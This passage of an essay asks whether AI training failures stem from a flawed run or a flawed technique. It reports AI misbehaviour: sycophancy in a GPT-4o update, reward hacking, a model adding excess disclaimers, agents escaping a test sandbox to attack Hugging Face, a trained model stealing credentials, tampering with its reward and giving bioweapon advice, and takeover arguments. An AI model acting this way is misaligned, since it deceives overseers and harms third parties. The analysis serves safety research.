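Several changes can combine in this way without any error in the code. Suppose that the main reward favours a balanced answer over a flattering one by 1 point, and that two changes each add 0.6 points to the flattering answer. Suppose also that both answers were equally likely before training. The formula for the best policy in OpenAI's 2019 experiment, with β = 0.2, then gives these results:

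| Changes made | Flattering answer's lead in reward | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1.0 | 0.7% |
| First only | −0.4 | 12% |
| Second only | −0.4 | 12% |
| Both | 0.2 | 73% |

The rewards add up, but the behaviour changes far more than the sum of the two separate effects. Adding the two increases in the last column would predict 23%.

The example also raises a doubt about OpenAI's explanation. In the example, each change alone raises flattery from under 1% to 12%, which a test for flattery would detect. OpenAI had no such test in its release process, and it based its statement that each change had looked beneficial on tests of other qualities. Some or all of the changes may therefore have been harmful from the start, and one of them, perhaps the reward for thumbs-up, may have caused most of the harm alone.

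Before the release, expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's other tests looked good and most of the evidence from a small trial with users was positive. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

This case meets the conditions poorly. The first condition requires a stated method, and neither explanation includes a rule for how strong the main reward had to remain. OpenAI's Model Spec, a published statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but that is a standard for the finished model. OpenAI also didn't identify a departure. Its developers added the new reward on purpose, and the training program apparently used it as they intended. Withdrawing the update removed the flattery, but it reversed all the changes at once, so we can't tell from it which of them mattered.

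The run probably carried out a bad combination of rewards correctly. OpenAI did not claim otherwise. It criticised the choice of feedback in its first explanation, and the combination of rewards and the decision to release the resulting model in its second.

OpenAI could find out more with fairly little training. The three changes it names can be combined in eight ways, counting the original model with none of them. If OpenAI kept the models from its separate tests, it already has the original model, the three models with one change each and the released model, and it could test all five for sycophancy now. It would then need to train only the three models with two changes each, plus more to cover the unnamed changes. If the model with only the feedback change flatters people almost as much as the released one, that change was unsound. If no single change has much effect, the failure came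 from the interaction between changes.

### Exploitable tasks at Anthropic

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the assigned task. For example, a model asked to write a program might make the tests pass even though the program doesn't work. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom summarise the Anthropic paper's main result: models that learned to cheat on tasks from Anthropic's real training also began to misbehave in other situations.

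The study also tested a remedy that left the tasks exploitable. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers changed the model's training instructions to explicitly allow cheating, and the wider misbehaviour decreased. Instructions that strictly forbade cheating made it much worse.

This method is called inoculation prompting. In a related experiment described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers trained a model on examples of cheating, with prompts that asked for it, and the model did not learn to cheat. This may be because fine-tuning changes a model less when it is already likely to give the example answer. If it gives that answer with probability p, the loss −log p pushes the answer's log-odds up with strength 1 − p. For a model that cheats 90% of the time when asked and 5% when not, an example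 of requested cheating pushes with strength 0.1 and an example of unrequested cheating with strength 0.95, so the request removes most of the pressure to change. A strict prohibition may do harm because a model that cheats anyway is rewarded for disobedience, which can carry over to other tasks.

Anthropic's results suggest that the wider misbehaviour depends on an interaction between the exploitable tasks and the wording of the instructions, so neither is the whole cause.

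The answer therefore depends on what the developers wrote down. If the technique was to reward the model for solving the task, a task that rewards cheating departs from it. A reviewer can show this by collecting the reward without solving the task, whatever the trained model does later. If the technique was to reward the model whenever the tests pass, the run followed it exactly, and the technique produced the misbehaviour. Neither description includes permission to cheat, so adding it creates a new technique.

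A later experiment gives stronger evidence that the tasks were at fault. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model about the size of Claude Opus on 80 production tasks that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward, and gave advice on making biological weapons when a grader would reward it for doing so. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack.

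The model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or where misbehaving would not have earned a high reward. Qi and colleagues also found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. Ordinary alignment tests would therefore have missed the misbehaviour almost entirely.

The experiment does not separate the effect of more reinforcement learning from the effect of training on exploitable tasks, since the model differed from its earlier version in both ways. Separating them would require giving another copy the same amount of training on repaired versions of the 80 tasks. Anthropic's production models offer a partial substitute, since they have also had a great deal of reinforcement learning and did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. But they have also had alignment training, which Anthropic found can substantially reduce reward hacking.

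Anthropic came closer to the third condition in a production run. In February 2026 it noticed that Mythos Preview, still in training, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version from before the model learned these habits, changed the tasks and continued. This is almost the experiment an investigator would want, but a company trying to finish a model has no reason to repeat it or to run the faulty version again for comparison.

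During the pause in April, Anthropic also flagged more than 10% of its production tasks for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some flawed tasks had stayed in training longer than necessary. These ordinary quality control failures support the view that the tasks departed from what Anthropic wanted, but they don't show what a perfect set of tasks would have produced.

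### The dispute over the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had intended the models to solve the test's problems inside that environment.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four kinds of misbehaviour that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication between agents, and agents taking over one another's goals. OpenAI examined a training run that had contributed to the main model involved and found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during the run and that training had reinforced them. It says that this "may have contributed" to what happened later.

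The test itself also mattered. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. OpenAI had not trained the agents thoroughly enough to stop when a task was impossible, and it now plans to reward them for stopping.

OpenAI also blames missing safeguards. The model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall by a factor of more than 100 when it runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) likewise calls the company's monitoring inadequate. Better safeguards could have prevented the incident or stopped it early, but their absence doesn't explain why training produced a model willing to carry out the attack.

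*Deviant Machines* (2026) compares three differing accounts of what the agents were trying to achieve. Hugging Face concluded that the agent was apparently looking for the solutions to the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents most often joined in because they were curious about the scoring program and hoped to trick it. OpenAI found that most of them already had the right answer but wrongly reasoned that the grader would also check how they had obtained it. In all three accounts the agents were concerned with the test's answers or its scoring, so the question is why training had made a good score so important to them.

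Baum argued in December 2026 that reward optimisation itself favours such behaviour. If so, the technique is at fault, and fixing individual tasks will not be enough. Anthropic gave a different explanation in August, based on its own experiments. It found that defective training tasks, which either allow cheating or can't be solved without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. It does not consider them the only cause of its own incidents or those at other companies.

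Several findings support Baum's side. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites earlier research showing that reward hacking increases as training optimises harder against an imperfect measure of what people want. In a study of o3 and newer models, OpenAI found that models reasoned more about how they were being graded as capabilities training went on. This happened across diverse environments, so a few badly built tasks probably don't explain it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites news reports of similar incidents involving models from Google and Meta, which had hacked other companies. A shared method is an obvious possible cause, though the companies may all have built bad tasks.

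The best evidence for the other side is the experiment by Qi and colleagues. In one simulation that copied the main features of the Hugging Face incident, the model trained on exploitable tasks attacked the simulated company to get the answer key, but the earlier version of the model did not. They therefore consider reward hacking in training a plausible risk factor for the real incidents. They are right to be cautious, because another language model simulated the results of every action and the experiment did not use OpenAI's model or tasks.

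A simple calculation shows how the two explanations are related. Suppose that a model solves a task honestly with probability s, and that a fraction h of the tasks also pay for cheating. If the model tries honestly first and cheats only when it is stuck, its average reward is higher than that of a model that gives up by

h(1 − s).

With h = 10% and s = 60%, cheating adds 0.04 to the average reward. Training favours it whenever some tasks pay for it and the model is sometimes stuck. If cheating on a sound task also costs a penalty c, the gain becomes

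(1 − s)(h − (1 − h)c),

which is negative once c exceeds h/(1 − h), or about 0.11 in this example. Reward optimisation therefore creates the pressure, but the tasks and penalties determine whether it favours cheating or honesty.

In this calculation h is fixed, but in practice it depends on the model. OpenAI found that an agent had earned a high reward by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in its training environment. A weaker model could not have exploited the flaw, so the task would have been sound for that model. Anthropic also acknowledges that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. The disagreement is then about whether developers can repair tasks as fast as models learn to exploit them.

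*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely than earlier models to cheat on complex tasks. Reward optimisation evidently doesn't have to produce as much cheating as it did before. However, both companies have been working on training tasks, monitoring and alignment training at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to better tasks alone.

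The incident only partly meets the three conditions. OpenAI had rules against internet access and communication between agents, but these are requirements on behaviour, and breaking them doesn't show that the model's training departed from the stated method. A reviewer can prove, without referring to the incident, that a particular task rewarded cheating. But OpenAI improved its monitoring tools with hindsight before it searched the training run, so it needs to apply the same tools to runs whose models behaved well. If cheating increased just as much in those runs, the increase does little to explain the incident. Finally, nobody has published results from repeating the training with only the exploitable tasks repaired.

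That repetition would be the most direct test of the dispute. OpenAI could start from an earlier version of the model and train some copies on the original tasks and others on repaired ones, with the same amount of reinforcement learning and several seeds for each. If only the first group attacks other systems in simulations, the original tasks were responsible. If both groups do, Baum's explanation becomes much more likely. Trait Selection Decomposition, Apollo Research's method for measuring training pressures, could help show which rewards made the behaviour spread in the original run.

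| Failure | Verdict | Missing evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's penalty on written reasoning | The run was flawed, and this probably caused the silence about shortcuts | A dated rule against such penalties, and repeated pairs of runs that differ only in the penalty |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | The run probably carried out a bad combination of rewards correctly | Sycophancy tests of models with each change alone and with each pair of changes |
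| Reward hacking in Anthropic's tasks | The tasks were at fault if the technique was to reward real solutions; the technique was at fault if it was to reward passing tests | The description written before training, and equally long training on repaired versions of the same tasks |
| OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face | Undecided between exploitable tasks and reward optimisation itself | Repeated training from an earlier version of the model with only the exploitable tasks repaired |

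## Whether a technique that is easily broken can be called correct

People can disagree about what "correct" means even after a complete investigation. Suppose the developers in the invented example have found the reversed comparison file. The rate of false statements ended below 2% in all ten runs with the corrected file and near 9% in all ten runs with the reversed file. The case meets all three conditions for blaming the run.

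Some people would conclude that the technique was correct and somebody made a mistake. Others would say the two sets of runs followed different recipes and so tested different things. Still others would object that most large projects contain a bad file somewhere, so a technique that one bad file can ruin was never correct.

### Keeping the technique and the run apart

The best argument for keeping the distinction is that it helps developers fix failures. Developers who find the reversed file can correct it, keep everything else and expect the next run to work. If no technique existed apart from the failed run, they would have nothing to keep. Other companies couldn't learn from the failure either, since their files are different and the lesson applies only if they use the same method. Developers already fix bugs this way. When they corrected the averaging error in three post-training libraries,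 the fine-tuned models improved without any change to the idea of fine-tuning.

Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) support part of this view in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, although their subject is responsibility. They acknowledge that many people contribute to a trained model, often without knowing one another, but they regard tracing a harm to its source as a solvable technical problem. They also observe that as tools improve, a bug once thought unavoidable can become a sign of negligence. Judging a programmer negligent requires a standard that the programmer failed to meet.

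However, a technique can be "correct" in this sense no matter how often people fail to carry it out. If nine in ten teams make a mistake that ruins the result, the tenth team's success still shows that the method works when followed exactly. A company choosing a method would also want to know that the other nine failed.

### Treating only the full recipe as real

"Preference training" covers thousands of different procedures, and a developer needs a full recipe to produce a model. Small differences between recipes can matter a great deal. Cooper and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing only the order of the training examples had a surprisingly large effect on a tumour-detection model. On this view, a run with a different order tests a different procedure, and developers who report one successful recipe have shown nothing about a general method.

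The same argument applies to repeated runs of a single recipe. Even Chang and colleagues' same-seed reruns produced noticeably different models. If different results mean different procedures, then each run is its own procedure, and nobody can repeat it.

Treating every recipe as a separate object also makes it hard to explain why some methods work in so many places. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with a reward model and reinforcement learning in 2019, and other developers have since used the same approach with different models, data and code. If one method had worked in 18 of 20 laboratories and another in 5 of 20, a new laboratory with its own data would have good reason to try the first. But if every recipe were a separate object, the earlier successes would not be evidence that the method would work there.

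Counting the laboratories that report success with a technique can exaggerate the evidence for it, because laboratories are more likely to publish successes and because they share components. Cooper and colleagues point out that developers seldom write their own model architectures and optimizers, and instead use toolkits and pretrained models that large companies release. If twenty laboratories use the same library and base model, they have tested something much closer to one implementation than to twenty. A fairer count would include only separately written programs and separately pretrained models.

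In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, compares their working recipes to those of alchemists. More politely, he also compares them to the recipes of early metallurgists, who recorded which mixtures and temperatures gave good alloys but knew nothing of crystal structure. Metallurgists could still reuse a recipe, so it described something more general than one batch of metal. But they couldn't predict which new recipes would work, and developers have the same difficulty when they change their data or scale.

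### Making tolerance part of correctness

Engineers also judge a design by what happens when people make ordinary mistakes. The Chernobyl nuclear reactor, which exploded in April 1986, shows why. Soviet experts at first blamed its operators for breaking the rules. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a revised report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how much the design required of them.

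One important quantity was the reactivity margin, which measures how much reactivity the reactor would gain if operators withdrew all the control rods. The equipment that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. At low power the operators had to rely mainly on experience and intuition, and they might have to make as many as 1,000 adjustments an hour.

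The rods had a more serious fault. A graphite section hung below the part of each rod that absorbed neutrons. When a fully raised rod began to drop, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which sped up the reaction there. This could happen at the start of an emergency shutdown. According to an operator's account in Nuclear Engineering International, the regulations required a shutdown if the margin fell below 15 rods, but the reactor's documentation never mentioned this danger. Staff thought the limit was there to help them control how power was distributed in the core.

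Reactors of this type had run for years, so the design worked under favourable conditions, but engineers still changed it. According to an IAEA article, between 1987 and 1991 they installed 80 to 90 more absorbers in each reactor, raised the margin to 43–45 rods and made the shutdown system more effective. The article also criticises equipment that imposed "undue requirements" on staff.

Yudkowsky gives an example from machine learning in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Early neural networks usually passed signals through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), and later ones through the ReLU, max(x, 0). The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so ten layers of sigmoids multiply a gradient by at most (1/4)¹⁰, or about one millionth, unless large weights compensate. The ReLU's slope is 1 for every positive input. Researchers took decades to find and popularise this simpler, more robust choice. Yudkowsky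 expects the first attempt to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to depend on methods as fragile as sigmoids, because nobody will have found the robust ones yet.

One objection is that correctness and tolerance are different properties. A single wrong character can ruin the factorial program, but nobody concludes that its algorithm is incorrect. A developer also can't say which errors a technique tolerates without defining an error, which requires distinguishing the technique from a run of it.

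Developers can meet this objection by stating which mistakes their promised result allows for. If they promise fewer than 2% false statements and one reversed file pushes the rate higher, that refutes the promise only if it was meant to hold despite such a file, and not if it assumed that people would follow the method exactly. People can then argue about how much developers should promise, which is more useful than arguing about the word "correct".

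### Writing and testing a tolerance requirement

A tolerance requirement needs a list of errors and a largest size for each. Without size limits no technique could meet it, since completely reversed rewards would train any model to make false statements. The developers in the example might choose this list:

| Error | Largest size covered |
|---|---|
| Reversed comparisons | One file in ten |
| Wrong learning rate | Half or twice the stated rate |
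| Missing data | 5% of the comparisons |
| Duplicated data | One file read twice |
| Failed safeguard | One automatic check does not run |

With X again standing for the final rate of false statements, the requirement could be that for each error E on the list,

Pr(X < 2% | E) ≥ 0.8.

At least four runs in five must then succeed even when somebody makes one of these mistakes. The technique can meet this requirement by working despite the error or by including a check that finds it. For instance, a program could compare 100 pairs from every file with the raters' original records and start only if they match.

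The last row is included because safeguards fail too. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Viking 1 lander, which NASA designed to accept software updates by radio from Earth. In 1982 an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

To test the requirement, developers would have to plant each error and train several times with it. Fourteen runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that a technique succeeds at least 80% of the time, so five errors need 70 runs. The technique has to pass a separate test for each error, so a longer list makes a good technique more likely to fail without making a bad one more likely to pass. A technique that fails in only 1% of runs has about a 49% chance of passing all 70. If the developers allow one failure per error, they need 22 runs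 for each, or 110 in all, and the good technique's chance of passing rises to 90%.

These tests cover one error at a time, but large runs often contain several. If a run has 200 places where something can go wrong, each with an independent 1% chance, it will contain two errors on average.

| Errors the technique can survive | Chance that the run succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Any one | 40% |
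| Any two | 68% |
| Any three | 86% |

A technique that tolerates single errors is three times as likely to succeed, but its chance of success is still below one half. A technique that survives each error separately may still fail when two occur together, because errors can interact. Testing all ten pairs of the five errors would take another 220 runs, at 22 runs per pair. Most developers could afford this only with small models, and they would then have to assume that larger models tolerate the same errors.

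### When there is no second attempt

How much error a technique must tolerate depends on how serious a failure would be. If a company can recognise a bad model and train again, a technique that fails half the time costs about twice as much as a reliable one. But if the company has only one attempt, the same technique gives it an even chance of disaster.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think humanity will have only one attempt with superintelligence. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses "Before" for the period in which an AI can't kill everyone or resist correction, and "After" for the period in which it can. Developers can safely test their techniques only Before, but the techniques have to work After.

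An AI with a real chance to take over is in a different situation from any AI in a test. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these tests to making a colleague the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would be a safe dictator of a country. The townspeople are watching him and can still remove him. Developers could deceive a weaker AI into believing it had real power, but they would learn only about AIs weak enough to fool.

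If this is right, the third condition for blaming a run can never be met After, because it requires people to correct the fault and train again. The claim that the technique was right but the run was flawed might be true, but nobody could use it. The essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* adds that the problem need not be especially difficult. Inventors who built a steam engine without brakes could learn from the mistake, but a comparable oversight in a superintelligence could kill everyone.

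But a technique that tolerates a list of errors would not satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, because their main worry is that conditions After will differ in ways nobody has listed, so that even a flawless run could fail. Yudkowsky's example is NASA's Mars Observer, which went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during 11 months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics very well, but ground tests could not reproduce those 11 months.

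The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he says Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that nobody can learn anything from earlier failures. Christiano expects developers to learn a great deal from experiments and trial and error. Yudkowsky denies making the stronger claim and says engineers do learn from earlier attempts, though often too little. France, for example, used the lessons of the First World War to design the Maginot Line, its border fortifications, but Germany still broke through the Ardennes in 1940.

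The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), points out that having only one try isn't alarming in itself. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try because the water could be poisoned, but it almost never is. People also sometimes succeed at hard things the first time, such as the Moon landing, by practising in similar but safer conditions until they are confident. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore also depends on the claim that no safe conditions are similar enough to the real ones.

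Carlsmith also suggests avoiding some critical tries. If defences are good enough and power is spread widely enough, no single AI could take over, and people could survive one badly trained model. It would be harder to prevent a group of AIs from taking over together, especially if people depended on some of them to restrain the others. Under this proposal, the tolerance for failure comes from the world around the training method rather than from the method itself.

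Some people hope that gradual progress will help, with each aligned model supervising a slightly stronger successor. A comment on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replies that moving gradually from survivable failures to fatal ones still requires generalising from the first to the second. Smaller steps greatly reduce the total risk only if they cut the risk per step by a much larger factor than they increase the number of steps. If one large step has a 10% chance of catastrophe, replacing it with ten small steps that have a 1% chance each lowers the total risk only to 9.6%. If each small step has a 0.1% chance, the total is 1%.

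In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Sam Marks calls the remaining disagreement quantitative. Marks thinks each level of capability carries some risk of irrecoverable catastrophe and that work with weaker AIs can reduce this risk substantially. Historical analogies can't show how large that reduction is. A Lawfare review of the book likewise finds its central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

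Current evidence partly supports both sides. Ordinary alignment tests would have missed the misbehaviour of a model Anthropic trained on exploitable tasks, which is a small version of the failure Yudkowsky and Soares describe. But this failure was survivable and happened in a simulation, and Anthropic learned from it, as Christiano would expect.

If a company can withdraw a model, fragility is mainly a drawback, and distinguishing the technique from a particular run of it is enough for most purposes. But when nobody could withdraw the system, even Carlsmith's Moon-landing standard requires confidence before the attempt. Developers who can't name the ordinary errors their technique can tolerate don't have that confidence, even if the technique would work when implemented perfectly.

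### Who answers for a flawed run

The choice between blaming the run and blaming the technique also affects who has to answer for the harm. *Accountability in a computerized society* (Nissenbaum, 1996) described four barriers to holding people responsible for what computers do. One was the habit of calling mistakes in modelling, design and coding "bugs". Programmers said that bugs were inevitable in any large system, and the public came to accept them as a drawback of "a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". Nissenbaum's account of blame requires a faulty action that caused harm, and people who see a bug as inevitable don't look for one.

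Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues think machine learning makes this excuse more plausible. Some mistakes are unavoidable in a statistical system, and developers may call them features of the method. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If it examines 10,000 people, about 600 get a wrong result, and the developers can tell each of them that the program is performing as promised. If accuracy falls well below 94%, they can call that a bug. By switching between the two answers, they can avoid responsibility for any error.

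A language model developer could do the same by calling a bad model an unlucky run when critics question the technique, and a normal result of the technique when they question the run. Stating an acceptable failure rate in advance makes this harder. But Cooper and colleagues also warn that people can avoid responsibility by treating a stated rate as a fact of nature. Somebody chose to accept a 6% error rate, or a 10% chance of a failed run, and should have to defend that choice to the people it may harm.

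Companies usually have more to gain from blaming the training run than the technique. They can keep the technique, their published claims about it, and their customers' trust in other models trained the same way. They can also attribute the fault to an engineer or a supplier and fix it with one more run. Nuclear Engineering International reports that after Chernobyl, Soviet representatives similarly blamed the operators to save face and avoid possible sanctions against their nuclear industry. Several of the accusations were false, and a dated copy of the rules would have shown that some of those the operators had supposedly broken appeared only after the accident.

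Blaming the technique suits the engineers who carried out the run, competitors who sell another method and campaigners who want companies to stop using this one. It can also suit the company, because if every laboratory uses the technique, the company can say that the whole field made the same mistake and nobody in particular was careless.

People's motives for offering a diagnosis are a reason to check it, but they can't show that it is false. The Chernobyl operators had an obvious interest in blaming the reactor, and later evidence largely supported them. According to the IAEA's summary of the revised report, the advisory group shifted its emphasis from the operators' actions to the faulty design of the control rods.

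The law can sometimes avoid the dispute. Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability for some harms, which means that whoever is best placed to prevent the harm pays for it even if nobody proves fault. Someone harmed by a model would then not have to show whether the run or the technique was to blame. The developers would still need to know which it was to decide what to repair, and they would have a financial reason to find out.

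### Records that an outsider could check

When experts reviewed the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the Soviet analysis was based on sparse and inaccurate measurements, and the reviewers lacked the evidence to judge whether the operating rules suited the reactor. They found the official explanation plausible and did not try to construct others. An outsider who gets only a company's own account of a failed run is in much the same position.

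To do better, the outsider would need records that the developers made before and during the run:

| Record | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| A dated description of the technique, with the promised result, accepted failure rate and tolerated errors | Whether the developers changed their claim after the failure |
| The full recipe, including versions of software libraries | Whether the run departed from the description |
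| Intermediate versions of the model and a log of every change | When the failure began and what people had just changed |
| A random sample of the model's training answers with their rewards | Whether the program rewarded what the description required |
| Results of all runs, including abandoned ones | Whether failures were as rare as the developers promised |
| Faults found in successful runs | Whether the fault they blame is usually harmless |

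Companies often refuse such access. Cooper and colleagues observe that suppliers of AI systems cite trade secrets to keep out independent auditors. A company could protect most of its secrets by publishing only a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. After a failure, it would give the files to an auditor bound to confidentiality, who could use the fingerprints to confirm that they were the originals.

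A fingerprint proves that a file existed on a certain date, but the training run might have used a different file. To check, the auditor could start from one intermediate version of the model, repeat a short stretch of training with the recorded files and compare the result with the next version. The two should match exactly if the program is deterministic. Otherwise, the auditor would need several repeats to learn how much difference to expect, and a small departure from the recorded files could go undetected if its effect fell within that range.

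Cooper and colleagues also recommend auditing each stage of development separately instead of examining only the finished system or waiting for something to go wrong. In the invented example, auditing the data before training could have caught the reversed file while it was still easy to correct.
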